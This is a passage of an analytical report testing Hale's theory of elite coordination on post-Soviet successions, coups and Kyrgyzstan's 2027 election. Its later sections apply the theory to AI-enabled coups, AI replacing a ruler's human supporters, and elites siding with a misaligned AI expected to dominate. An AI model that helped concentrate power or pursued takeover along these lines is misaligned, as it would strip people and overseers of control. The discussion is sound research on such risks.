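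In November the KNB arrested the head of the state railways and Nurlan Zhakupov, the head of Samruk-Kazyna, a state fund with assets worth around 40 per cent of the country's annual output. Umarov had listed Zhakupov among the younger officials who owed their careers to Tokayev. Five days after the arrests, Tokayev dismissed Yermek Sagimbayev, who had run the KNB since January 2022. Eurasianet's *Intrigue In Kazakhstan's Top Echelons Of Power Playing Out Behind Closed Doors* reports that the president's spokesman called the corruption case "beyond doubt" while blaming the security agencies for unexplained "lapses".

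Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests* reports these events alongside speculation about Tokayev's future. The events resemble the fighting among Russian security services in 2007, but an ordinary corruption case, or a KNB chief who acted without permission, would look much the same from outside. None of these reports identifies an official or magnate who has started to organise behind Karin or anyone else.

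## What the cases share and what larger samples show

The table compares nine successions or possible successions that elites in seven post-Soviet countries faced between 1999 and 2022. Its last column shows the time from the day the old leader left office or lost control until most networks had accepted one new patron.

| | Did elites expect the leader to go? | Known date | Leader's popularity | Heir | Did elites split? | Time to regroup |
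|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1999–2000 | Yes | 2000 | Very low | Putin | Yes | Under three months |
| Georgia, 2003 | Yes | 2005 | Low | None established | Yes, from 2001 | About six weeks |
| Ukraine, 2004 | Mostly | 2004 | Low | Yanukovych | Yes | About five years |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2005 | Many doubted it | 2005 | Low | None named | Yes | Under four months |
| Azerbaijan, 2003 | Yes, through illness | 2003 | High, according to Hale | His son Ilham | No | None needed |
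| Turkmenistan, 2006 | Only rumours of illness | None | Unknown | None | Not openly | Hours or days |
| Russia, 2007–2008 | From the presidency, perhaps not from power | 2008 | Very high | Medvedev | Infighting, but no rival candidate | None needed |
| Russia, 2020 | Uncertain | 2024 | At a low point | None | No | Putin stayed |
| Kazakhstan, 2019–2022 | Already retired, but still powerful | None | Target of protests by 2022 | Tokayev | They hedged, then left him | Weeks |

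Yeltsin, Shevardnadze, Kuchma and Akayev were all unpopular, and each had a date by which he was supposed to leave office. Elites split under all four. Heydar Aliyev in 2003 and Putin in 2008 also faced such a date, but Hale counts both as popular, and no large group of their supporters backed a rival. If popularity made no difference, the chance that the two presidents who avoided a split would be the two popular ones is one in fifteen. That figure depends heavily on Aliyev, whose popularity is hard to check. If he is counted as unpopular, the chance that the one remaining popular president would avoid a split rises to one in three.

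Of the four presidents whose elites split, only Yeltsin handed the office to his own candidate, and only he had found an heir with majority support nationwide. Kuchma also had an heir, so having one was not enough. In Turkmenistan and Kazakhstan, where no date was known in advance, a few people in the capital settled the succession before anyone else could organise. A known date seems to help a president's opponents partly because it gives them time to find a candidate, raise money and learn where the others stand.

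The table leaves out Bakiyev and Yanukovych, who both fell when they were not approaching the end of their terms. A list made up only of successions will make a theory about successions look stronger than it is. Medvedev's presidency also fits the theory badly, because elites kept following Putin while Medvedev held the office that was supposed to be their focal point.

The cases in which presidents lost control differ most in how quickly elites regrouped afterwards. Georgian and Kyrgyz elites did so within months, while Ukraine's took about five years. For most of those years, Ukraine had a constitution that divided executive power.

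### Constitutions and political closure

Hale's broadest evidence about constitutions comes from Freedom House's political rights scores, which run from 1 for the most free countries to 7 for the least. The Soviet Union scored 7 when Gorbachev took over in 1985 and 4 in 1991. The twelve post-Soviet states outside the Baltic averaged 4.67 in 1992 and have not done better since.

The eleven reversals in this average, which Hale reads as a sign of regime cycles, are weak evidence by themselves. Twenty-five annual scores give twenty-three opportunities for a change of direction, so a score that moved up or down at random each year would reverse eleven or twelve times on average. The twelve countries' scores did not move together, which is more useful evidence. Their presidential elections fall in different years, so openings that follow successions should too. But other kinds of local crisis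 would also occur at different times in different countries.

Hale's comparison of constitutions is stronger. Of the twelve countries, only Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine were more open in 2015 than the Soviet Union had been in 1991, and none of them had a presidentialist constitution. The only other country without one was Kyrgyzstan, which was much more democratic than its Central Asian neighbours. If constitutions were unrelated to openness, there would be a 1 in 55 chance that the three most open countries were all among these four. Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan had also grown more closed under their earlier presidentialist constitutions, apart from temporary openings.

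Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the constitutions may result from openness rather than cause it. According to Hale, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan adopted theirs during revolutions, when the victors wanted to stop anyone from concentrating power again. He attributes Georgia's to a president in his final term who wanted either to weaken his successor or to come back as a strong prime minister. In all three countries, power was already divided or about to change hands. Politicians who control a single pyramid rarely volunteer to share the top office, so divided constitutions will tend to appear where no single pyramid exists.

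The European Union's influence is a simpler rival explanation. Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine all signed association agreements with the EU in 2014, and Hale accepts that the prospect of joining restrained governments in Romania and elsewhere. He replies that the EU never treated the first three as credible candidates, which was fair when he wrote in 2016. Kyrgyzstan helps his case more, since it is thousands of kilometres from the EU.

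The original presidencies are better evidence about cause, because most of them did not grow out of a local balance of power. When Gorbachev created a Soviet presidency for himself, the leaders of the republics had reason to acquire their own so they could bargain with him. By the early 2000s, every non-Baltic state except Moldova had a directly elected president who had brought parliament under control and built a political machine to win re-election. But nearly every republic made the same choice, so there is almost nothing to compare them with. They also shared seventy years of Soviet rule and an economic collapse.

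Events since 2015 have weakened the pattern. Sadyr Japarov came to power in Kyrgyzstan after protests against a parliamentary election in October 2020. *Kyrgyzstan Presidential Election Draws Eleven Applicants, Including Japarov* (Yermasheva 2026) reports that he won the presidency in January 2021 with 79.2 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of 39.16 per cent. The country replaced its mixed system with a presidential one several months later. As in Ukraine in 2010, one man had become dominant under a constitution meant to prevent it, and he obtained the stronger presidency afterwards. Georgia has also become much less open under a parliamentary constitution, with power gathered around Bidzina Ivanishvili, a billionaire who holds no state office.

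Hale had allowed for something like this, noting that Moldova's Communist Party captured all the major posts in the 2000s without a presidentialist constitution, and that a popular enough network can overpower any constitutional design. A divided executive probably slows elite coordination when rival networks are fairly evenly matched, but does little once one is clearly ahead. A strong presidency may at first result from one network's victory, and could then make closure last longer.

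### How presidents and their chosen successors do in elections

*Presidential Succession and Democratic Transitions* (Baturo 2007) tests the idea on a much wider sample of 90 presidential elections between 1990 and 2004 in countries that were at best partly democratic, most of them outside the former Soviet Union. Baturo counted as a successor anyone from the departing president's party, any relative, and anyone the president had picked or campaigned for. He mainly asked whether the election brought a democratic breakthrough, defined as an improvement of at least one point on Freedom House's scale and three on Polity, another index of democracy.

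| | President ran | President did not run |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | 67 | 23 |
| Democratic breakthroughs | 8 (12 per cent) | 12 (52 per cent) |
| Average first-round vote for the president or successor | 68.6 per cent | 49.9 per cent |
| Vote as a multiple of the ruling side's previous vote | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Average vote where observers alleged fraud | 71.5 per cent | 43.8 per cent |
| Average vote where they did not | 66.1 per cent | 49 per cent |

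Sitting presidents lost only five of the 67 elections. In the other three breakthroughs, they either did not take part or did not lose. Chosen successors won eight of the 20 elections they contested. Versteeg and colleagues found a similar success rate, two in six attempts, among later presidents who tried to install a successor they could control.

The figures on fraud are especially relevant to Hale's theory. Presidents did better in elections with alleged fraud than in cleaner ones, while successors did worse. Baturo suggests that successors may be less able to rig a count when nobody is sure who will be in charge. Officials who falsify results for a president expect him to stay in power and reward them, but those who do it for a successor who loses could go to prison. However, the data cover only allegations of fraud, and a weak successor may cheat more clumsily because he is already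 losing. Baturo warns against relying on these figures.

Presidents who step down also tend to govern freer countries. In the two years before the vote, civil liberties averaged 4.2 on Freedom House's seven-point scale, where 7 is least free, if a successor ran and 5.1 if the president did. Presidents with the firmest control often remove their term limits and run again instead of putting forward a successor. Freedom House (2026) reports that the authorities in Tajikistan rewrote the rules in 2016 through a broadly worded and heavily manipulated referendum. Some of the gap between presidents and successors must come from this selection.

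Baturo therefore estimated the effect while controlling for the country's earlier level of freedom, economic growth, protests, foreign aid and investment, the unity of the opposition and recent openings in the region. An otherwise average election has an estimated 8 per cent chance of a breakthrough, which rises by 34.8 points when the president does not run. The standard error is 15 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie between about 5 and 64 points. Similar adjustments shrink the difference in votes from nearly 19 points to 8.3. Other differences between these countries therefore account for more than half of the raw gap, but successors still do worse.

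The president's absence matters less in regimes with a dominant ruling party, where it raises the chance of a breakthrough by only about 13 points. Six of the eight successors who won had such a party, including those in Mexico in 1994 and Mozambique in 2004. The other two were Putin in 2000 and Ilham Aliyev in 2003, whom Baturo describes as presidents in all but name before the vote. This pattern is close to what Levitsky and Way would expect. It also fits Hale's reasoning, because a party that has handed over power before gives elites a reason to believe it will keep its promises.

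Baturo's results cannot show whether elites or voters hurt successors more. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings obeyed his term limit in 2000 after nearly two decades in power. His vice-president, John Atta Mills, lost the election despite having the support of the ruling party, the army, the media and Rawlings himself. If that description is right, the country's strongest networks stayed with Mills while voters left him. Voters may have been tired of the government, or less afraid of it once Rawlings was off the ballot. Judged by election results alone, Ghana would count as support for the lame-duck theory, even though the elite desertion central to the theory is missing.

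In Senegal in 2000, elites changed sides even though the president was not a lame duck. Abdou Diouf had governed since 1981 and was running again. He came first in the opening round but fell short of a majority. The opposition united behind Abdoulaye Wade only after that, when Moustapha Niasse, a former minister, joined him in return for the post of prime minister. Much like Russia's Duma election a few months earlier, the first round showed everyone at once that the favourite could lose.

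Maltz (2007), in *The Case for Presidential Term Limits*, also argues that term limits help opposition parties take power, citing Croatia in 2000 and Kenya in 2002. According to Dixon and Landau, his sample covered 99 regimes in 92 countries between 1992 and 2006, including 52 authoritarian regimes that held elections. Croatia is an awkward example because Franjo Tuđman died in office in December 1999, shortly before the vote. Like a term limit, his death removed the incumbent, but it didn't give elites years of notice.

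Where no term limit applies, a leader's age can give elites a rougher idea of when he will leave office. Baturo names Egypt and Syria among the countries without a limit. When the Arab uprisings reached them in 2011, Hosni Mubarak was 82, with an election due that September and open speculation about his son Gamal as a successor. The army let him fall after eighteen days of protest. Bashar al-Assad was 45, and most of his senior commanders stayed with him through years of civil war. He held power until December 2024. The contrast fits Hale's theory, but many Syrian commanders belonged to Assad's own Alawite minority and had reason to fear any successor.

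### Defections from Russia's ruling party

Elites also desert leaders who are not about to leave office. In *Elite Defection under Autocracy*, Reuter and Szakonyi (2019) studied this with data on 4,291 candidates of Russia's ruling party. They expected politicians to defect when unsure that the regime would keep giving them a share of its spoils, such as offices and contracts. They found more defections where the authorities shared power with the opposition, restricted access to spoils or lacked formal institutions.

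The finding about the opposition points to a dilemma for rulers. A governor who gives a committee chairmanship to a Communist may prevent a protest, but a loyal member of his own party was probably hoping for the same post. Hale tends to describe elites as worrying about who will be in charge, while the politicians Reuter and Szakonyi study also have to worry about what they will get from a leader who is clearly staying. Both worries are about future rewards, and a lame duck may be a leader who raises them for everyone at once.

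Candidates with a personal following or business connections were the most likely to leave, because they could pursue a political career without the regime's help. This supports Radnitz's argument about private wealth with far more cases than the colour revolutions provide. It also suggests that, in the ten-network illustration at the start of the report, a network's threshold for backing the president should depend partly on how well it could survive outside his coalition. The networks most valuable to him would then be the first to leave.

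However, a candidate for office risks much less than a governor or an oligarch. Hundreds of candidates can leave a ruling party without weakening the president, whereas Shaimiev and Rakhimov alone changed the balance of Russian politics when they joined Primakov. The study is good evidence about who is inclined to defect, but weaker evidence about what brings down a chief patron.

### Kyrgyzstan before the January 2027 election

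For five years after the upheaval of 2020, Kyrgyzstan had two powerful leaders. Japarov was president, and his old friend Kamchybek Tashiyev ran the State Committee for National Security, the country's main security service. In Kommersant's *Prezident Kirgizii pokonchil s dvoevlastiem* (2026), the analyst Stanislav Pritchin says that the two had been competing for power all along and that Japarov was slowly losing. By early 2026, in Pritchin's view, Tashiyev controlled all the security agencies except the interior ministry.

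Tashiyev also had allies elsewhere. Abdymen, in *President of Kyrgyzstan Unexpectedly Removes Closest Ally from High-Ranking Position*, reports that people Tashiyev had recommended held posts in the cabinet and in regional government, especially in his native south. The speaker of parliament was a close ally from the same region. A parliamentary election in November 2025, which Kommersant's source says was Tashiyev's idea, was supposed to strengthen both men. Pritchin thinks Japarov may instead have seen the new parliament as a sign that his own position was weakening.

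At the same time, nobody could be sure when Japarov's term would end. Voters had elected him for six years under the old constitution, but the 2021 constitution set a five-year term. In late January 2026 Iskhak Masaliyev, a former member of parliament, said publicly that the president's legitimacy might soon be open to question. Seventy-five retired public figures then called for an early election. Some people expected Tashiyev to run, although he had ruled it out.

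On 10 February Japarov dismissed Tashiyev, who was in Munich for medical treatment. RFE/RL's *Kyrgyz President Reshuffles National Security Leadership Amid Political Tensions* reports that people close to Tashiyev called the news "completely unexpected". The new acting chief, Jumgalbek Shabdanbekov, had run the department that protects the country's leaders. Six days later Japarov dismissed the ministers of transport, the environment and emergencies, whom SITA's *Kirgizský prezident odvolal troch ministrov, upevňuje si moc pred voľbami* describes as close to Tashiyev.

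Japarov's explanation changed during that week. He first said he had acted to prevent a split in society and between state institutions, then added that he had not meant Tashiyev. After dismissing the ministers, he said people close to Tashiyev had tried to stir up tension between political and regional groups. He may have learned something new between these statements, or felt safe enough by then to accuse them.

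The next day, the Constitutional Court settled the question about his term, which Japarov had asked it to clarify. It ruled out an early vote and set the election for January 2027, according to Europa Press' *Kirguistán convoca elecciones presidenciales para enero de 2027 en plena crisis política*. It also ruled that his current term counts as his first under the new constitution, so he can serve one more. Tashiyev had returned to Bishkek by 18 February, when Cutler (2026) wrote about the break in *Japarov Breaks the Kyrgyz Tandem*.

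Within eight days, Japarov had removed both the man most likely to become the expected successor and the legal doubt that might have made Japarov himself look like a lame duck. The order of these moves makes sense if he understood the danger as Hale does. By the end of February, any official in the south who had been unsure in January about staying close to Tashiyev had clear reason not to. Tashiyev resembles the over-powerful heir in Zhou's model, whom a ruler with many years ahead of him has good reason to remove. But the evidence cannot rule out that two ambitious men with rival power bases fell out for reasons unrelated to an election.

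Eleven people have applied to run in the election on 27 January 2027, and Tashiyev is not among them. Japarov's rivals include Masaliyev, two businessmen, a former judge, and former heads of the financial police and the migration service. Yermasheva lists no serving minister or governor among the rivals. By mid-November Japarov had collected 60,000 signatures, the maximum allowed, while only one other applicant had passed the 30,000 needed to register.

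Voters may sign for several applicants, so these numbers are a poor guide to how people will vote, but they may reflect caution. Voters can sign through the government's digital platform this year, so an official who supports a rival that way leaves a record with the state. The authorities have also tightened the media laws and extended restrictions on rallies in central Bishkek. The field so far looks as Hale would predict if elites expect the president to stay, though repression would produce much the same field whatever they privately expected.

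### Measuring what elites expected

Most of the evidence for Hale's theory concerns elites' behaviour, although the theory is about their beliefs. Researchers can therefore easily infer elites' expectations from the same desertions or loyalty that those expectations are supposed to explain.

The same problem can affect how researchers describe elite unity. Baturo writes that no elite split occurred in any of the eight elections that a chosen successor won. But he also reports that two former vice-presidents of Zambia ran against the ruling party's candidate in 2001, and he calls the divisions there severe. The eight also include Russia in 1999, even though its most powerful governors had joined the opposition. In both countries, the successor's victory seems to have made an earlier split look unimportant.

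Public facts from before elites deserted the leader, such as Yeltsin's term limit and poll ratings, are the best available protection against hindsight in most of the post-Soviet cases. They show what elites had reason to expect, but not what any particular governor believed.

Hale and Colton (2017), in *Who Defects?*, come closer to measuring beliefs directly. They interviewed the same Russians in 2008, when United Russia was at its strongest, and again soon after many of its supporters had abandoned it in 2011 and 2012. Some defectors had changed their opinion of the party, but there was also a chain reaction in which people left after seeing others leave. Those who left early tended to think the regime had less popular support. They were usually younger, less exposed to social pressure and more dependent on other people to interpret events. Neither the media nor enthusiasm for democracy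 played much of a role.

This is good evidence that beliefs about other people's loyalty can cause desertion to spread. But Hale and Colton studied ordinary citizens, who could change their vote in private and had little to lose. A governor chooses in public, may have better information and could lose everything. The people who switched first in the survey also had less information of their own than others, a description that doesn't fit Shaimiev.

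Governors and magnates are unlikely to give honest answers in the middle of a succession, but researchers could look for traces that elites leave before they change sides openly. Where a president's associates own listed companies, share prices on the day of a health rumour show what investors think those connections will be worth without him. Bank records, property purchases abroad and leaked correspondence can reveal hedging by people who remain loyal in public. Television coverage can be dated to the hour, so researchers could check whether a channel's owner became more favourable to a challenger before or after the polls moved. The people who code this material should not know how each succession ended, and the sample should include presidents who were expected to leave but kept their allies.

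The clearest test of Hale's theory would be a forecast recorded in advance. If Japarov wins in January, his second and last permitted term will end in early 2032. Putin thought that Russian officials would start looking for his successor about two years before his term ended. The same timing in Kyrgyzstan would be early 2030. If Japarov is healthy, popular and still bound by the term limit, the theory implies that his main networks should hold together in 2028 and begin to quarrel over the succession by 2030 or 2031. A large desertion in 2028 or a calm final year without an agreed heir would count against the theory.

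## If elites expect the people who control AI to dominate

In the post-Soviet successions, elites tried to guess which politician would hold power next. Elites could try to make the same guess about companies or governments if they came to believe that whoever has the strongest AI will end up in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme form of this belief, which concerns superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. On this view, the first developer to build it could forcibly stop every rival programme and so make its own dominance permanent. Whoever controlled the system could also subvert any existing political or military authority.

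Belief in such a winner would work somewhat differently from the governors' belief in Primakov. Much of Primakov's strength came from the expectation that he would win, and he lost it when people stopped expecting that. An AI developer also gains from being the favourite, because investors bring it money and engineers want to work there. But their confidence can't make a system work if the research fails, so the expectation is only partly self-fulfilling. The stakes are also higher. A governor who chose wrongly in 1999 could make his peace with Putin or wait for another election, but waiting would not help against a permanent winner. The AI race also has no end date set by a constitution, so elites don't know by when they must choose.

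### Coups and the appearance of success

Military coups are a closer comparison than elections because officers may have only hours to pick a side. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to War on the Rocks, earlier scholars had written mostly about the causes and results of coups and seldom studied failed attempts.

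Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, the same kind of problem that Hale's governors face. He rejects the idea that it is like a battle, which the stronger force wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup has a chance, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

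Most officers therefore want to join the winner, and a plotter's main task is to convince them that he has already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. The plotter bluffs senior officers into believing that most of the army has changed sides. If nobody contradicts the claim, each officer can take the others' silence for agreement. Tokayev was already president, but he benefited from something similar in January 2022, when Nazarbayev said nothing for almost two weeks.

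Singh finds a strong correlation between plotters' rank and their success. This supports his theory, because a general who claims to have the army behind him is easier to believe than a sergeant. But a general also commands more troops, so the correlation would also exist if military strength decided coups. Singh's detailed study of seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 is better evidence of what officers believed at the time, although the people he interviewed already knew how each coup had ended.

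The evidence against the idea that coups work like elections is a little clearer. Good Authority's reviewer once argued that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that an overwhelming majority there rejected military rule. Singh replied with the example of Mali, and the reviewer now accepts that public opinion was a poor guide. Popularity may matter more for keeping power than for taking it. In another Ghanaian case, soldiers returned power to a more democratic government after discontent spread through much of society.

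The failure rate of one half is hard to interpret. *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of being hanged. If so, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters accept, and we can infer little from it about the governments they attack. In Capozza's model, an officer's influence comes from his weapons, his command and how close he is to the centre of power. Extra numbers add nothing, so the choices of a few well-placed people matter far more than in the ten-network example, where every network has equal weight.

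### When a majority does not know its strength

In 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, applied Singh's ideas to AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that one third of an army ought to lose to the other two thirds. Davidson agreed that it would if the two thirds knew they were on the same side, but said that if they didn't, even a tenth of the army may be enough.

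A small example shows why. Suppose ten of 100 officers support a coup and the other 90 prefer the government. Compared with staying quiet, an officer gains 1 if he openly opposes a coup that fails and loses 4 if he opposes one that succeeds. Let p be the chance that enough others will oppose it. He speaks up only if:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

So p has to be above 80 per cent. If all 90 officers put it at 70 per cent, all 90 stay quiet, and ten officers take over a country whose army mostly opposes them. If the 90 could first show publicly how many they were, each would know that many others opposed the coup, and it would fail. Davidson points out that this is hard because once the new rulers seem to be in charge, it is dangerous to ask who is against them.

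Expectations also help protect stable democracies. Forethought explains that these countries rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer in such a country who hears that the army has joined a coup has good reason to doubt it.

AI could weaken this protection even while armies still consist of people. Forethought suggests that a leader with much better AI than anyone else could gain more control over information, and so make his success look inevitable. AI systems could also help someone seize power by doing nothing, as people can. Davidson says it might be enough if a tenth of an army's AI systems were loyal to one person and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Designing AI to stay neutral in such a crisis may therefore help whoever acts first.

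Singh's theory would explain less as automation advanced. Plotters have to persuade soldiers because soldiers can refuse. A person who commanded enough obedient machines would have far fewer people to persuade. Singh says that coups are not battles, but a coup under these conditions would look more like one.

### A patron who can replace his supporters

Chief patrons can't govern without governors, officials and businessmen, so these people can ask for something in return, as Luzhkov's survival as mayor of Moscow suggests. Forethought argues more generally that even dictators rely on others, because armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, and that this spreads power through society.

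Advanced AI could end this dependence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would no longer need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings if AI that followed his commands could perform the state's key functions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group could use highly advanced AI to organise a coup, which traditionally needs many conspirators. In Davidson's example of Ghana, the soldiers needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function, but he thinks sufficiently powerful AI may make it possible to replace people who refuse.

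Hadshar discussed the same change in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, saying that anyone who wants to launch a coup, run Amazon or invade a country now needs many people to cooperate, which limits how extreme the project can be. Forethought adds that a leader might take power with human help and later replace everyone who helped him, including his closest allies.

These arguments depend on AI that can do nearly all the work of soldiers and officials. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this would require much more advanced systems than existed then, and that full automation would take time. Until then, even the leading developer would need engineers, chip suppliers, power companies and a tolerant government. Elite expectations would matter most in this period, when these groups could still help or obstruct the expected winner.

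*Elite collective agency and the state* (Ertürk 2019) explains that a state's threats are credible only if it can carry them out without too much difficulty, and that elites can influence how difficult this is. The state can easily punish one member of the elite who disobeys while the rest comply, but punishing them is much harder when they refuse together. Elites would lose this influence if a ruler could use AI to watch and arrest people without anyone's cooperation. A joint refusal would no longer make punishment much harder, so his threats would stay credible whatever elites did.

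In this situation the established elites would be lame ducks. A general is powerful because soldiers obey him, and a governor because officials and voters do. If everyone expected machines to replace the soldiers and officials within a few years, people would already discount the general's and governor's promises and threats, as Russian elites discounted Yeltsin's. Hale applies the idea only to leaders, but his reasoning covers anyone whom others expect to lose the ability to reward and punish.

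Elites who are losing bargaining power have some reason to join the expected winner early. A chip supplier can demand more from an AI developer that still needs its chips than it can when the developer is about to make its own. But the supplier has to collect its reward at once, because the developer will have little reason to honour a promise later. Even a reward received in advance may not be safe, since a ruler strong enough to do without his supporters can probably take back what he gave them.

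Whether early support makes sense therefore depends on how the winner will treat supporters compared with opponents. Suppose a magnate has assets worth 100 and cannot change the AI leader's chance of winning. If the leader fails, the magnate keeps 100 by having stayed out or 80 by having supported the leader. The table gives three possibilities for what the magnate keeps if the leader wins.

| What the winner does | A supporter keeps | An opponent keeps | Supporting him pays if his chance of winning is above |
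|---|---|---|---|
| Needs his supporters and rewards them | 40 | 10 | 40 per cent |
| Replaces his supporters | 15 | 10 | 80 per cent |
| Replaces his supporters and takes everything from opponents | 15 | 0 | 57 per cent |

If the leader no longer needs supporters, the magnate is harder to attract, because loyalty earns him only 5 more than opposition. The leader can partly offset this by treating opponents worse. In all three rows, the magnate is better off if the leader fails, but he will still support the leader once victory looks likely enough. So elites might unite behind a leader who controls AI even if nearly all of them would prefer that leader to lose.

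In Capozza's model, a reputation for savagery at first helps plotters, because undecided people hurry to join before they end up among the losers. Past a certain point it deters them, since "a junta feared enough is a junta not worth joining". A leader whom everyone expected to discard all human supporters might be feared that much, and elites would then have more reason to fight him than to join him. So the prospect of being replaced clearly reduces what elites can demand, but it makes them join early only if they expect the leader to treat supporters noticeably better than opponents.

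### Companies, presidents and rival states

Elites would also need to agree on whom to join. A head of state has an advantage because everyone already recognises the office. Davidson thinks a president could argue that military AI should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. He thinks such obedience would go against the intent of the American constitution, which limits the president's control over the army. But he isn't confident that the text rules it out, because its drafters did not foresee an army of robots.

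The head of an AI company has no such office. Davidson says he knows of no arms manufacturer that used its own weapons to stage a coup. He suggests this is because the weapons need soldiers, who have been trained to respect the law, and because several rival manufacturers would have to conspire. He expects autonomous weapons to remove the need for soldiers, and the number of companies with the most powerful AI could fall to one, two or three. He admits that a corporate coup is a speculative idea. The nearest precedents are American companies, such as the fruit company behind the phrase "banana republic", that arranged coups in much poorer countries.

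Several AI developers of similar strength would resemble Hale's competing pyramids. An official who quarrelled with one developer could turn to another, and each developer would have reason to expose the others' abuses. A single national project would be closer to a single pyramid. Forethought recommends against such a project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, partly because outsiders would struggle to check its work and every part of the government would depend on one supplier.

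Governments may attack an expected winner rather than side with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that if the United States were clearly on course for an overwhelming military advantage, China might use force to stop it while it still could. Yeltsin's associates likewise had more reason to fight in 1999 as Primakov's victory looked more likely. People side with an expected winner only if they can imagine a tolerable life under it, and the leaders of a rival nuclear power may not be able to.

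### Why elites might block a winner, and why they might not

Most people in power would lose if one company or leader came to control everything. Hadshar accepts this as a serious objection to her own view. She counts some of today's elites and people at trailing AI companies among the losers. A report she co-wrote is fairly hopeful. It argues that because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even the most powerful leaders have reason to support safeguards, and could then keep one another in check.

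This argument is strongest while the race is open. Once a front-runner emerges, it has less reason to accept limits, and its rivals have to decide whether to resist or join it. Elites who want to prevent a permanent winner would therefore do best to agree on limits before they can tell who that would be, even though the danger seems most remote then.

Hadshar gives several reasons why they might fail to agree. The current checks on power developed over centuries and work at human speed, while AI might change the balance of power much faster. People may also not notice what is happening, whereas the 90 officers in the example knew that a coup was under way. Hadshar expects little openness by default about what the best systems can do, what private deals powerful people have made, or who is using the computing power. It could also be hard to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent shift in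 power.

Wars, unemployment or arguments about whether AI is sentient could take up everybody's attention in the meantime. The change might also never produce a single event that brings opponents together, because a slow loss of control over government involves no violation as clear as breaking a term limit. Hadshar describes a country that still holds elections, but where a few oligarchs use AI to influence who the candidates are and what voters know, and decide foreign policy themselves.

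Some elites may not want to resist. Hadshar expects AI to bring enormous returns to people who own capital, so many elites could become much richer while losing political influence. Kazakhstan's magnates accepted a similar bargain in 2022, when most kept their businesses and stayed quiet. But their new president still needed them to run those businesses, and a leader who controls AI might not. Investors who expect to keep their gains are assuming that courts, or some group of equals, can still restrain that leader.

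Not all of Hadshar's scenarios end with one ruler. In the milder ones, a fairly broad set of organisations takes over the important decisions and elections matter less. She would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving. Elites can therefore be well informed and attentive and still doubt the extreme outcome, because they think the technology will fall short of it or that several competitors will stay close together.

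Her preferred remedies include more openness about what AI companies can do, and access to the best AI for legislators, judges and investigative journalists, which would help people notice a dangerous lead. But openness could also start the rush to side with the leader that it is meant to prevent, because once one company is shown to be far ahead, every official and investor would expect the others to side with it. Elites who want to block a winner need to know how many others would resist, as well as who is ahead.

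### Elite conduct towards AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Officials and businesses have many ordinary reasons to side with an AI developer. A ministry may want the best product, an investor may expect the shares to rise, and a politician may want a data centre in his region. They engage in anticipatory coordination only when they give up something now to gain the favour of a developer they expect to dominate, partly because they think others will do the same. They would then pay more than the product was worth to them, and they would switch developers when the expected winner changed, even if prices and quality had not.

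Large investments in AI are weak evidence that elites are coordinating around the developers they expect to dominate. In January 2025 President Trump announced a private investment of $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, according to a Reuters report that Forethought cites. The investors' hope of profit and the president's hope of jobs and political credit are enough to explain the announcement. To show anticipatory coordination, one would need to find investors who accepted bad terms to stay in a developer's favour, or officials who said privately that they could not risk opposing it.

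Forethought also notes calls in the United States, including one from a congressional commission, for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A government that set up such a project would be trying to become the winner itself. Politicians could support it because they expect AI to determine who dominates the world, but that would not mean they were backing a company.

A firm or ministry that works with several developers at once is also hard to classify. It may want to compare products or avoid depending on one supplier. It may also be hedging, as Russian governors did with Unity in October 1999.

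Other conduct in 2026 suggests restraint. In July, AI employees issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Developers still need their employees, which gives those employees some bargaining power that automation could later take away. A joint letter can also help them find out how many colleagues agree, which the 90 silent officers could not do. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning or refusing to work on a new system, so it is weak evidence of what the signatories would do if their own company seemed about to win.

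On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The companies might have signed because they feared that one of them would win outright, but they might also have wanted to avoid stricter laws, reassure customers or please the president. If they signed to please the president, the accord would be evidence of Trump's power over them, and patronal politics would explain it without any expectation about AI.

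The accord does not give one company a special position, which is consistent with elites still regarding the race as open. But because it is voluntary, a company that expected to gain a decisive lead could ignore it, and the others might have little time to respond. How the companies behaved then would be more informative than their signatures. If suppliers, investors and officials began to abandon the other five companies before anyone could buy or test the leader's new system, price and quality would not explain the shift well.

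## If elites expect a misaligned AI to dominate

Elites might also come to expect that an AI system will hold power itself. AI safety researchers worry most about a misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Hale's theory concerns human patrons, and no published work seems to apply it to AI. Whether an AI could be an expected successor in his sense therefore has to be inferred from the post-Soviet cases and recent work on conflict and bargaining between humans and AI.

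The governors who joined Primakov in August 1999 provide a useful comparison. Five conditions made their move sensible.

| Condition | Russia in August 1999 |
|---|---|
| Elites expect the newcomer to win | Primakov looked like the next president |
| They know that others expect it | Commentators openly predicted victory for his bloc |
| The newcomer can reward and punish individuals | A president could direct money and prosecutors |
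| They can show loyalty early | Governors could join his bloc before the election |
| Formal rules do not protect those who refuse | Courts offered little defence against a hostile president |

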